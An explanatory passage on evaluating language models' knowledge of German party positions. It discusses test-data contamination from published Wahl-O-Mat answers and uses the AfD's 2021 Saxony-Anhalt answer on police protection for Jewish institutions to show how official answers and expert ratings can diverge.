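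Bundesdruckerei's *Find the right language model with MÖVE*, a project page from the state-owned company behind the public-sector benchmark, explains that the team keeps its own test data secret so that developers can't train on them. The team can't protect the parties' answers in this way.

The overall score therefore can't show how well a model would do on a new statement, but comparing election years would be a partial check. OpenAI released GPT-4o Mini in July 2024 and Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, both before the February 2025 election, while the parties' answers from 2013, 2017 and 2021 had been online for years. Researchers could test whether these models did worse on 2025 than on earlier elections, and whether models trained later showed the same drop. The second comparison would help show whether the drop came from a lack of memorised answers or from harder statements,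 although later models would also know more about the 2025 campaign.

### Police guards for Jewish institutions

A party's official answer and an expert rating can differ without either being wrong. Before the 2021 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, parties responded to the Wahl-O-Mat statement that Jewish institutions need permanent police guards. The Greens and the SPD agreed, and the AfD disagreed. But the AfD began its justification, which Batzner and colleagues reproduce in part, by saying that it wants to ensure protection permanently, so its objection may have been to the method of protection.

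Experts would very probably place the AfD towards the law-and-order end of a scale from civil liberties to law and order. A model that reasoned from such a rating could easily predict that the party would support more police protection for Jewish institutions, and the benchmark would mark it wrong because the party answered "disagree". Another model might answer "disagree" because it assumed that a radical right party wouldn't want to protect Jewish institutions. The benchmark would mark that answer right, though the party gave a different reason.

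| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Did the AfD in Saxony-Anhalt endorse this statement in 2021? | The official answer |
| Does the AfD generally favour tougher policing? | The expert rating, if the panel is right |
| Does the AfD want Jewish institutions to have protection? | Neither, though the written justification is evidence |

The two references also describe different levels of a party, since the state party answered the questionnaire while the Chapel Hill survey rates the national party. Expert ratings also cover broad subjects, and PolitPro's *Germany*, a web page that plots German parties by their 2019 Chapel Hill ratings, carries a warning that its chart can't show where they stand on specific topics.

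Answers like the AfD's are especially useful for testing knowledge because a party's general ideology doesn't predict them well. Researchers could find more by looking for statements on which a party answered differently from the parties it usually agrees with. To do well on those statements, a model would need some information about the party's actual replies.
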